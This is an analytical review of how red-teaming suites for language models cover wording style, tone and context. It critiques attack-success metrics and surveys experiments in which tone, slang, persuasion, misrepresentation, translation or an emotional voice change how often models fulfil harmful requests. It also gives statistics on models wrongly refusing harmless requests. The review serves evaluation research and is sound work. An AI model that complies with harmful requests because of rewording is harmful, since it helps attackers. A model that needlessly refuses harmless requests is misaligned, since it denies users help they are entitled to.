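# Measuring how well red-teaming datasets cover style and tone

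## Red-teaming suites and what it means to cover style

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which by the 1960s used "red team" for the Soviet side when modelling Soviet behaviour. Computer security later adopted the idea. In AI, the target is usually a language model, and the attacker looks for inputs that get the model to do what its developer trained it not to do, such as explain how to make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines red teaming more broadly, as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse.

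Red teaming is popular and loosely defined. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, most of them run by companies, and found no consensus on scope, method or reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as a pillar of AI risk assessment, and adds that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. In April 2025 two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, registered a joint project for guidance on red teaming AI systems, and the first item in its scope is definitions and terminology.

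A red-teaming suite is a fixed set of adversarial prompts that testers run against one model after another, unlike improvised red teaming, where people try prompts as they think of them. Reusing the same prompts makes results repeatable, but it also means that every run misses whatever the suite's makers left out. They can leave out a style of writing as easily as a kind of harm, and that omission matters because whether a model refuses a request depends partly on its wording.

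### From a seed request to a success rate

A suite usually starts from seed requests, which are plain statements of harmful things a person might ask for. The makers then word each seed request in several ways, called surface forms, such as in slang or as a line in a play. People write some of these, and attacker models (language models that write adversarial prompts) write others. Many researchers reuse existing datasets. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who make or use such datasets, ten of whom worked with sets that others had built. Reusing a dataset also carries over its flaws, and one interviewee complained that many entries in AdvBench, a widely used set of 500 harmful prompts, differ only superficially.

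Testers send every prompt to the model, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether each answer is a refusal or is harmful. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated this whole process. One model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers as offensive. The share of answers flagged, here 3.7%, is the attack success rate.

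Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show several ways the attack success rate can mislead. One is that the seed requests may not be harmful. The paper identifies a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps among 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had compiled as violations of company policies. A model that answers it has done nothing wrong, but the answer counts as a successful attack.

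The judge makes mistakes too. If a model's true success rate is α, the rate that testers should expect to measure is

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both actually fail half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge overcounts one model's failures and undercounts the other's, so the first appears to fail 60% of the time and the second 46%. The same could happen with two styles if the judge is worse at interpreting slang than formal prose.

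Testers can count seed requests instead of prompts and report the any-of-k rate, the share of seed requests for which at least one of k surface forms draws a harmful answer. This rate rises with k even when no wording works better than another. Repeatedly sampling answers to a single prompt has the same effect. At a 1% chance per try, 392 independent tries produce at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, with 392 answers per request, and 31% for a rival method, with only one.

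### Refusing too much

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use it. Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, is therefore also a failure, and testers need harmless prompts to measure it. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) sorted answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers, then computed the rate of refusals among harmless prompts and the rate of unsafe answers among toxic ones. Because an answer can be safe without being a refusal, the refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%.

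Across 21 models with public weights, the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of answering toxic ones unsafely were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and answered 0.30% of toxic ones unsafely, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and answered 29.71% unsafely. Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%, and Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on each, so a lower rate of one error does not always come with a higher rate of the other. One of the harmless messages that Llama-3-8B refused was a casually worded statement of pride in being Jewish.

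These are small models, and older over-refusal tests have become too easy for newer ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic suites are close to saturated on the six models it covers, which leaves little room to tell models apart. Models still differ widely on specialist requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20's refusals tracked the biological risk best, but it ranked only seventh by how often it refused. When a researcher uses a model to run a chain of laboratory software, one needless refusal stops the whole chain.

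### What a person asks for and how they ask

Style is how someone words a request, apart from what they are asking for. It includes register, dialect, spelling and genre. Tone is the part of style that conveys an attitude or emotion, such as fear, politeness or hostility. Context is what surrounds the request: earlier turns of the conversation, who the user claims to be, the language, and the product the model runs in.

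| The request for egg-free pancakes | What changes |
|---|---|
| "Could you please share a recipe for pancakes without eggs? Thank you so much." | Tone: polite |
| "HELP guests in 20 min and NO EGGS how do i make pancakes???" | Tone: panicked. Spelling and punctuation change too |
| "yo whats the move for pancakes w no eggs" | Register: slang |
| "OK, how do I make them?", after three turns about a child's egg allergy, breakfast ideas and pancakes | Context: the last message does not name the dish |

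The person wants nearly the same thing each time, but the panicked cook has also revealed a deadline, so a good answer would now be a quick recipe. Anyone who rewords a request to study style has to check whether the new wording also changes what counts as a good answer.

Context gets the least attention of the three. Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked only with single messages, although several thought longer conversations exposed failures that a single message did not. The language of a question can also change the answer, even when the question is innocent. One interviewee asked a model whether long phone use would harm their eyesight. In English, the model replied with a harsh warning and a sarcastic remark about going blind, but in Chinese it told them not to worry and to carry on.

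### Diversity, coverage and fidelity

Diversity, coverage and fidelity are different properties of a suite, and checking each one takes different information, though people who build suites often use "diverse", "comprehensive" and "realistic" almost interchangeably. Diversity is how much the prompts in a suite differ from one another, which a tester can work out from the suite alone. Coverage is how much of a stated range of styles, tones and contexts the suite reaches, so measuring it requires a list of what that range includes, often a style grid whose cells the makers try to fill. Fidelity is how closely the suite resembles what real users write, so measuring it requires a sample of real messages.

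Suppose a pancake-mix company runs a recipe assistant, and nearly all its users want the egg-free recipe. Of their messages, 94% are plain, 2% formal, 2% panicked and 2% in slang. Here are three ways to fill an invented suite of eight prompts for it:

| Suite | Diversity | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight formal letters about eight unrelated dishes | High | Low: one style of four | Low |
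| One pancake sentence, twice in each style, with a word or two altered | Low | High: four styles of four | Low: six of the eight prompts are in styles that 6% of messages use |
| Eight short, plain requests for egg-free pancakes | Low | Low: one style of four | High |

Even careful random sampling would often produce a suite much like the last one. If the company drew eight real messages at random, there would be a 61% chance (0.94 to the eighth power) that all eight were plain.

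Similar mismatches occur in practice. *RedTopic* (2025) reports that CALM, a method that explicitly rewards variety in words and sentences, still produces prompts on a narrow set of topics. A good diversity score can mask a gap in style in the same way. A practitioner in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category of a published risk taxonomy, which is evidence of coverage but little evidence of fidelity.

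Coverage also depends on who wrote the list. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and concluded that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", because the instructions limit in advance which harms an exercise can bring up. The same applies to style, since a suite can fill every cell of its grid and still not test dialect if the grid has no row for it.

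### Two uses of a suite

How much a gap matters depends on what the suite is for. One use is to estimate how often a deployed model will fail. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the attack success rate in this setting as an estimate of a probability over a stated distribution of requests. For style, that means weighting each style by how common it is:

expected failure rate = sum over styles of (share of requests in that style) × (attack success rate in that style).

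The other use is to find any way the model can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof", and one good example is enough. Even a rare failure matters, because an attacker who meets a refusal can reword the request until something works.

Suppose harmful requests to a general chatbot have the same mix of styles as the requests in the pancake example, and attacks succeed 1% of the time in plain or formal wording, 2% in slang and 30% in panic. The expected failure rate is 1.6%. A suite with no panicked prompts would put it at 1.0%, which is wrong but perhaps tolerable. However, someone using that suite to find the chatbot's weakest point would put the highest failure rate for any style at 2% instead of 30%. A suite with equal numbers of prompts in each style would reveal the weak point but give an overall rate of 8.5%, more than five times the true rate, so its makers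 would have to reweight the results before quoting a failure rate for users.

In general, leaving out a style that makes up 0.1% of requests can shift the estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A team that only wants the estimate can reasonably skip that style, but its rarity doesn't justify skipping it when the team is searching for failures.

A high success rate doesn't show that a search was thorough, either. When Perez and colleagues trained their question-writing model with rewards for offensive answers, its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a comparison of two search strategies from ASPIRE, another red-teaming project. The strategy that kept returning to what had already worked succeeded more often than the exploring strategy (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities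 (24 against 81).

### What a gap does to the worst case

Damianakis and Psounis put the case for coverage as an inequality. Their subject is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, but the reasoning applies equally to styles. Let C be the set of all styles and S the ones a suite includes. Let R(s) be the share of attacks in style s that the model withstands when the attacker does as well as anyone could in that style. Then

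lowest R(s) among the styles in S ≥ lowest R(s) among the styles in C.

Every style in S is also in C, so adding the missing styles can lower the minimum but cannot raise it. The two minimums are equal only when S contains a weakest style in C. In the chatbot example, the minimum is 70% for the full set and 98% for the set without panic.

A gap in style coverage can push an average attack success rate up or down. Dropping the panicked prompts from the evenly balanced suite cuts its rate from 8.5% to about 1.3%, while dropping the plain ones raises it to 11%. But a gap can only make the worst case look better than it is, so a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety unless the testers can say which styles they tried. Bengio and colleagues make the broader point that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when a red team has had limited access or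 resources.

The condition that the attacker does as well as possible is easy to overlook, and real tests often don't meet it. Damianakis and Psounis report that Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to stick to a single technique. An attacker free to use every technique should do at least as well as one limited to a single technique. The general attacker did worse, presumably because it didn't make enough use of the technique that worked. A suite with three weak panicked prompts has the same problem, because its makers can count panic as covered and still know little about how the model handles it.

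## Experiments that change the tone or register of a harmful request

Researchers test the effect of wording by comparing how often a model answers different versions of the same harmful seed request. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested eleven tones and reported that changing the tone can raise the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points. That figure seems to come from comparing eleven attempts with one, which makes it much less alarming than it looks.

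### Eleven tones, sixteen models

Panda and Rai drew 512 seed requests at random, 200 from HarmBench, 156 from MultiJail and 156 from JailbreakHub. They made two versions of each request in every tone. The template version inserted the original request word for word into a fixed sentence. For the rewrite version, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reworded the whole request, with instructions to keep its meaning. Sixteen models answered the resulting prompts, and GPT-4.1 also judged the answers.

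Here are the HarmBench results for seven of the models, in percent. The last column gives the rate when GPT-4.1 reworded the prompts neutrally before the model received them.

| Model | Unstyled | Templates | Rewrites | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.5 | 23.5 | 63.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.5 | 45.5 | 74.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
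| Phi-4-mini | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 11.5 | 28.0 | 11.5 |
| Grok 4 | 14.0 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 5.5 |
| Mean of all 16 | 10.4 | 19.8 | 36.1 | 11.0 |

Llama-3.2-3B had the 57-point rise. Within the Qwen family, larger models resisted rewrites better, but this didn't hold across all models. Llama-3.3-70B did about as badly on rewrites as the 3B model, while the small Phi-4-mini did as well as the largest Qwen. Grok 4's rate on JailbreakHub rose only from 9.0% to 9.6% with rewrites.

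Panda and Rai also give a success rate for each tone, averaged over the models:

| Tone | HarmBench | MultiJail | JailbreakHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8 | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| Fearful | 13.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| Compassionate | 12.2 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| Sad | 9.8 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| Polite | 7.8 | 4.4 | 11.7 |
| Flattering | 7.3 | 5.1 | 12.2 |
| Pleading | 4.7 | 4.0 | 11.4 |
| Angry | 4.4 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
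| Threatening | 2.8 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| Scolding | 2.7 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3 | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| Mean of the eleven tones | 7.4 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| Unstyled | 10.4 | 4.8 | 32.1 |

The two tables are inconsistent. On HarmBench, the success rate averaged across tones is 7.4%, lower than for the unstyled request. Yet styled prompts as a group reportedly succeed 19.8% of the time with templates and 36.1% with rewrites. If those group figures were averages over the tones, the mean across tones would have to be between 19.8% and 36.1%.

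### Eleven tries against one

The group figures are probably any-of-k rates, with k equal to 11. Panda and Rai define the attack success rate as a share of all prompts, which would be an ordinary average, but they also write that the large increases show "at least one linguistic style" getting past a model's safeguards. The reported rates also support the any-of-k reading. All 32 styled HarmBench rates are multiples of half a percentage point, as they must be if the count is out of 200 requests, whereas a share of 2,200 styled prompts could fall on any tenth of a point.

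The unstyled rate comes from a single try per request. To see how much difference eleven tries can make, suppose every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then

any-of-k rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at the unstyled rate of 10.4% and k at 11, this gives 70%. Real tries are not independent, because a model that answers a request in one tone is more likely to answer it in another. If all eleven versions of a request always succeeded or failed together, the any-of-eleven rate would be 10.4%. The reported 19.8% and 36.1% both fall between these two extremes, so plain paraphrases with no change of tone could in principle have produced them.

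A slightly more realistic case reproduces the HarmBench numbers almost exactly. Suppose 60% of requests never succeed and the other 40% succeed on 18.5% of tries, whatever the tone. A single try succeeds 0.4 × 18.5% = 7.4% of the time, and at least one of eleven tries succeeds for 0.4 × (1 − 0.815^11) = 35.8% of requests.

Comparing the any-of-eleven rate with the unstyled rate can be misleading, as it is for JailbreakHub. Its requests succeed 32.1% of the time unstyled and 11.3% of the time in the average tone, so rewriting a request in a tone usually made it less likely to succeed. But the any-of-eleven rate for rewrites is 48.7%, which looks like a large increase. JailbreakHub comes from a study of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) found in the wild. Perhaps the rewrites succeed less often because they strip out tricks that some of the original prompts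 contain.

Comparing tones with each other is still fair, because each tone had the same number of tries. On HarmBench, the curious versions succeeded six times as often as the passive-aggressive ones. Hostile tones succeeded least often on all three collections. Curious, fearful and compassionate versions also beat the unstyled request when each got one try, by 2 to 3 points on HarmBench and about 2 on MultiJail. That effect is real if noise and accidental changes of meaning don't explain it, but it is much smaller than 57 points.

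Fearful wording also changes which requests succeed, more than the totals suggest. On HarmBench, 13.2% of requests succeeded with fearful wording and 10.4% succeeded unstyled, but only 3.5% succeeded both ways. That means 9.7% succeeded only with fearful wording and about 6.9% succeeded only when unstyled. A suite containing only fearful versions would therefore miss about two thirds of the requests that succeed unstyled.

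Panda and Rai explain the pattern by saying that models have learned to associate polite, curious or emotionally vulnerable wording with legitimate requests. This fits the results for curiosity and fear, but it doesn't explain why polite, flattering and pleading prompts all succeeded less often than unstyled ones on HarmBench.

The any-of-eleven rate is still useful for estimating what a persistent attacker can do. An attacker who tries all eleven rewrites gets a harmful answer to 36% of the HarmBench requests on the average model, and no individual tone comes close to that. But to show that tone was responsible, the experiment would need eleven neutral paraphrases of each request as a control.

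Rewrites also succeeded more often than templates, 36.1% to 19.8%, with eleven tries for each method. Panda and Rai attribute this to rewrites sounding more natural. But the templates repeat the request verbatim, while the rewrites change it each time, so eleven rewrites are probably closer to eleven independent attempts than eleven templates are.

### The neutral rewrite and the judge

As a defence, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 reword each prompt neutrally before passing it to the model. The average attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 11.0% on HarmBench, from 28.8% to 7.6% on MultiJail and from 48.7% to 5.7% on JailbreakHub. They take this as causal evidence that much of the attacks' success is due to style.

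Whether the neutralised rewrites provide the missing control depends on how Panda and Rai counted successes, which they do not say. If they neutralised all eleven rewrites of each request and counted a success when any one worked, the neutral versions are close to that control, and the evidence that tone matters is much stronger than the previous calculation suggests. However, eleven neutral versions of one request will be nearly identical, so they offer fewer real chances than eleven tones. If Panda and Rai ran one neutral version per request, most of the drop could come from going back to a single try. The neutralised HarmBench rate is close to the unstyled rate, as expected under either method.

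The JailbreakHub result suggests that neutralising removes more than tone. The neutralised prompts succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the originals, which had no added styling. This makes the rewrite more attractive as a defence, but it weakens the experiment as a test of tone. Panda and Rai tested the rewrite only on harmful requests, so its effect on ordinary users is unknown, and someone who knew about the defence could write prompts that still work after being neutralised.

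Errors by the judge, GPT-4.1, are a further source of doubt. Two people labelled 400 answers, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 92.5%. It missed a harmful answer in 6.0% of the 400 and wrongly flagged a harmless one in 1.5%. The success rates for the two models that wrote the answers imply that about 87 of the 400 were harmful, so the judge missed about 24 of 87, or 28%. All 400 were answers to unstyled prompts, and nobody checked whether the judge misses more or fewer harmful answers when the prompt sounds frightened or furious. A change in how many it misses could account for a difference of 2 or 3 points between tones.

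### Twenty rewordings, one try each

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) avoided the counting problem by reporting results for each type of rewording separately. The benchmark has 440 base requests, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm, all phrased as direct instructions. Xie, Qi and colleagues reworded every request in 20 ways, producing 8,800 more prompts, and reported how much each type of rewording changed the share of requests that a model fulfils. The model gets one try at each prompt, including the base requests.

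Six of the 20 rewordings are writing styles: questions, slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role play and misspellings. Five are persuasion techniques, such as a logical argument or an expert's endorsement. Four are encodings, such as Morse code, and five are translations.

Xie and colleagues tested how writing styles affected eight models' fulfilment of harmful requests. The effects were modest and inconsistent, except that technical terms raised fulfilment for every model, by 8 to 19 points. Slang raised it by 12 points for GPT-4o and lowered it by 11 for Mistral-7B. Phrasing the request as a question lowered it slightly for most models. The effect of uncommon dialects ranged from a 4-point fall to a 14-point rise.

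Persuasion worked far better, with increases of up to 67 points, but it is also the group that least resembles a change of style. An argument for answering adds content to the request, and misrepresentation, in which users lie about themselves or their purpose, should be classed as context.

The models above are from 2024. In November 2026, Latif, Dailey and colleagues ran all 20 rewordings on a newer set that included three large commercial models (*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, 2026). The table shows the percentage of requests fulfilled, averaged over the rewordings in each group.

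| Model | Plain instruction | Writing styles | Persuasion | Encodings | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024 test) | 30 | 40 | 90 | 25 | 30 |
| Llama-3-70B (2024 test) | 35 | 41 | 71 | 1 | 54 |
| Gemma-7B (2024 test) | 18 | 21 | 78 | 0 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026 test) | 17 | 19 | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026 test) | 18 | 20 | 45 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026 test) | 23 | 24 | 48 | 1 | 7 |

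On average, writing style makes almost no difference to how often the newer commercial models fulfil harmful requests. Persuasion no longer works on GPT-5.5, where the most effective single rewording is slang, with a fulfilment rate of 26.1%. Persuasion still works on the two Claude models, where a logical appeal raises fulfilment rates to 57.6% and 58.5%, more than double the rates for the plain instruction.

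Rewording still easily gets small open models to fulfill harmful requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of plain instructions and 91.5% of those using misrepresentation. With the most effective rewording, Qwen3-8B fulfilled 92.6% when it answered without visible reasoning and 98.0% with it. These rates are for a single rewording, so they are less inflated than rates that count a success whenever any of k rewordings works. Choosing the highest of 20 rates still slightly overstates the attack's success, but not by enough to explain a rise from 13% to 92%.

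A model can fulfil a SORRY-Bench request without doing harm, because the benchmark includes categories such as legal advice, which many developers are happy for a model to give. On the plain instructions, the commercial models fulfilled 17% to 23% of requests, but a different judge, which counted only substantive harmful help, flagged just 3.4% to 5.5% of their answers. Xie and colleagues also warn that an answer to a persuasive prompt may look like compliance, with a neat list of points, but contain nothing that helps. They trained their judge on human labels that included answers to reworded prompts, which is a clear advantage over checking it only on unstyled ones. Even so, the persuasion figures for Claude are better evidence that persuasion changes its behaviour than of how much harm follows.

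Low scores for encodings are even weaker evidence. In both tests, the researchers decoded every answer before judging it. If a model understood a Morse-code request but replied in ordinary English, decoding would turn its reply into nonsense, and the judge would count it as a refusal. Models that couldn't read the code also got the same low score.

Results for translated requests are similarly easy to misread. In the 2024 test, Mistral-7B's fulfilment rate fell by 28 to 58 points in Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, apparently because it struggled with the languages. Gemma-7B understood them better, and its rate rose by 55 to 60 points. The 2026 figures are encouraging for large commercial models, but they come from machine translations of the first 3,000 characters of each answer, which could lose harmful details. Smaller models can still refuse much less often outside English. *SomaliBench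 Eval* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 harmful prompts in English but only 7% in Somali, while Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell from 100% to 60%. Garbled answers don't count as refusals, so a lower refusal rate doesn't always mean that the model gave an attacker useful help.

### Dialect and authority in AIR-Bench

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes two rewordings of each base prompt, one in an uncommon dialect and one that cites an authority, such as unnamed cybersecurity experts. A language model wrote the rewordings, and people reviewed them and corrected those that had lost their original meaning. The base prompts cover 314 risks from government regulations and company policies, with several prompts for each risk, and the full suite has 5,694 prompts.

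The dialect version is a rough test. The instructions group regional dialects and the English of non-native speakers into one category, and a published example opens with "Mate" and drops the g from "cracking". A model could pass that test and still respond differently to speakers of Nigerian English, for example.

Across the whole suite, refusal rates for 22 models ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. These rates combine the base prompts with both rewordings, so they don't show the effect of either rewording. If base, dialect and authority prompts each make up a third of the suite, a model that refused 95% of the base and authority prompts but only 50% of the dialect prompts would still score 80%. Zeng and colleagues published every prompt, answer and grade, so anyone can calculate the separate rates. For newer models, the nearest comparison is the SORRY-Bench rerun,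 where writing styles as a group barely changed the refusal rates of large commercial models, but that result averages six styles and could also hide a problem with dialect.

### Tone of voice

Speech, unlike text, can make a request sound angry without changing its words or punctuation. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this to separate tone from wording in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. They synthesised recordings of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, keeping the speaker and the words the same. Each prompt was recorded in a neutral voice and in five emotions, with three levels of intensity per emotion. At least three listeners had to agree on the emotion and its intensity before a recording entered the set, which contains 8,320 recordings.

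Ten audio models answered the recordings, and the emotion that drew the most unsafe answers varied by model. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of the neutral recordings and 8.0% of the angry ones. With strong anger, the rate rose to 16.9%, or 88 of 520 requests, compared with 6 of 520 when the same requests were sent as text. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, disgust drew the highest rate of unsafe answers, at 4.8%, and anger the lowest of any emotion, at 2.8%. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate stayed below 0.4% throughout.

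An angry voice was thus the most dangerous for one model and the least dangerous for another, although angry text did consistently badly in Panda and Rai's experiment. Results for written tone evidently don't carry over to speech, and a suite that tests only one or two emotions could easily miss the one a particular model is most vulnerable to.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that medium intensity is often the most dangerous, but their evidence is thin. They looked at each model's worst emotion, and medium intensity was clearly the most dangerous for five of the ten models. One of those five, Qwen2-Audio, gave 18 unsafe answers at medium intensity and 13 at high intensity.

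Their results also show why counting refusals is a poor substitute for judging answers. SALMONN 7B refused angry recordings least often, giving no standard refusal phrase in 91% of cases, so a search for phrases like "I'm sorry" would have identified anger as its greatest weakness. Yet only 22% of its answers to angry recordings were unsafe, compared with 34% for neutral ones, which made anger nearly its safest emotion.

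### When wording makes a model refuse harmless requests

Fearful wording can also make a model refuse harmless requests more often. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a first-person statement of distress before otherwise unchanged harmless and harmful requests. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate for the harmless ones rose from 5.7% to 22.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 18.2% to 21.4%. Refusals included any answer that gave no substantive help, such as one that comforted the user but ignored the question. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero for Llama and reached only 0.5% for Qwen.

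This result fits poorly with the idea that fear generally weakens safeguards. On these two models, a distressed tone barely helped an attacker, but it made one model much less useful to a frightened person with an innocent question. A test suite with only harmful prompts would have shown almost no effect.

Context can have a similar effect. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes placing a supreme-court setting before harmless prompts that look risky. With this setting, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on sexual topics rose from 9% to 56% in French and from 6% to 59% in German, while Qwen 3's stayed near zero in both languages. Llama's increase contrasts with the results of SORRY-Bench, where citing an authority made harmful requests more successful.

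Changing a single word can affect whether a model refuses a request. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports an experiment on harmless requests that models had refused. Replacing one carefully chosen word with a synonym that has no association with harm lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so the drop did not come simply from asking again with a small edit.

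*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison of wording with other causes of over-refusal. It tested 16 open models on three harmless labelling tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive it is. The instructions were worded in nine ways, and most prompts asked how one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim or a disabled person, would label the text. Because the model had to predict the persona's view, the experiment doesn't show what happens when users describe *themselves* that way.

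The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona, and the wording of the instructions. Llama2-13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts, while Qwen2.5-32B refused none. Averaged over models and the two more sensitive tasks, refusals were most common when the persona was a Black person (14.7%) or a white person (12.3%), and least common when it was an able-bodied person (4.2%). Newer Llama and Qwen models refused much less than older ones, but Gemma2-9B refused 13% of the offensiveness prompts, up from 0.2% for the earlier Gemma-7B.

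The low ranking for wording should be interpreted cautiously because several of the 16 models almost never refused, so rewording could barely lower their refusal rates. Among models that did refuse, the instructions could make a large difference. Llama3-8B refused 23% of the offensiveness prompts overall, but 55% of those that let it answer at length instead of demanding a label. Some of that gap may come from how Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues detected refusals. They looked for opening phrases such as "I cannot", which a model told to reply with one word has less opportunity to use.

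## Separating the effect of wording from noise, changed meaning and hidden goals

When a model refuses one wording of a request and answers another, style is only one possible reason. The model might have answered differently by chance, the judge might have made a mistake, or the rewording might have made the request milder. Panda and Rai's eleven-tone experiment could not separate these explanations. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that separates most of them. It found that rewording seldom makes a model less safe on average but often changes which requests it answers.

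### A controlled test, step by step

**Researchers can fix the wordings in advance.** Zhou and colleagues took 370 seed requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violence, and sent the same five wordings of each to all five models. The wordings were the original English, a paraphrase (made by translating the request into a distant language, such as Japanese, and back), a Chinese translation, an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They used translation software for the middle three, because a language model might soften a harmful request unnoticed or refuse to reword it. Only the indirect or hypothetical question needed a language model, DeepSeek-V3.

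To check that the meaning survived, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each new form with the original. It judged the intent to be the same in 92% to 94% of the translated forms, but in only 82% of the indirect questions.

A rewording that slightly changes the meaning of a request, from "give me the steps" to "explain how this works", can look like a way around a model's safeguards when the model has only answered an easier question. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* describes an experiment on 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused. When the requests were rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead, models answered 263 of them on every try. If rewriting made no difference, models would have answered about 29 of them on every try.

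**The judge needs validating in every form.** Claude also judged all the answers, with the original request for reference. A person labelled 185 of them without seeing Claude's verdicts. Their agreement on which answers were unsafe was 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for the mixed form, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The **noise floor** is how much the results change when the prompt stays the same. Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. DeepSeek-V3 still phrased 98% of its repeat answers differently, but no request went from safe to unsafe on either model. An any-of-k rate needs this control so that one try at each of five wordings can be compared with five tries at one wording.

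A paired comparison uses each request as its own control, so only requests whose outcome changes count as evidence. With GPT-4o mini, 24 requests went from a safe outcome to an unsafe one when translated into Chinese, and 2 went from unsafe to safe. If translation made no difference, those 26 changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur roughly once in 100,000 tries.

Testing harmless requests too shows whether rewording weakens safeguards in particular or just makes the model's decisions less predictable. Zhou and colleagues did this by putting 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound risky, through the same five forms.

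### Small average effects, different failures

Testing four reworded forms on five models gives 20 comparisons with the original. Only 6 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and most of those were reductions in unsafe answers. The one significant increase was in Chinese, where GPT-4o mini's rate of unsafe answers rose from 7.6% to 13.5%.

The tests could detect only large differences, however. A typical comparison had only 26 requests whose outcome changed, enough to detect a split of about 20 to 6 but not one much closer to even. Some of the reductions are also questionable. Indirect questions cut DeepSeek-V3's rate from 18.9% to 6.8%, but they were also the form that most often lost the original intent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe answers in Chinese than in English (7.8% compared with 14.9%), even though it refused less often. About a third of its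 Chinese answers were neither refusals nor unsafe, compared with 14% in English. Zhou and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens, so some may have stopped before the harmful part.

The any-of-five rate tells a different story from the averages. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Unsafe: original | Unsafe: worst single form | Unsafe: any of five | Newly unsafe when reworded | Harmless requests newly refused |
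|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

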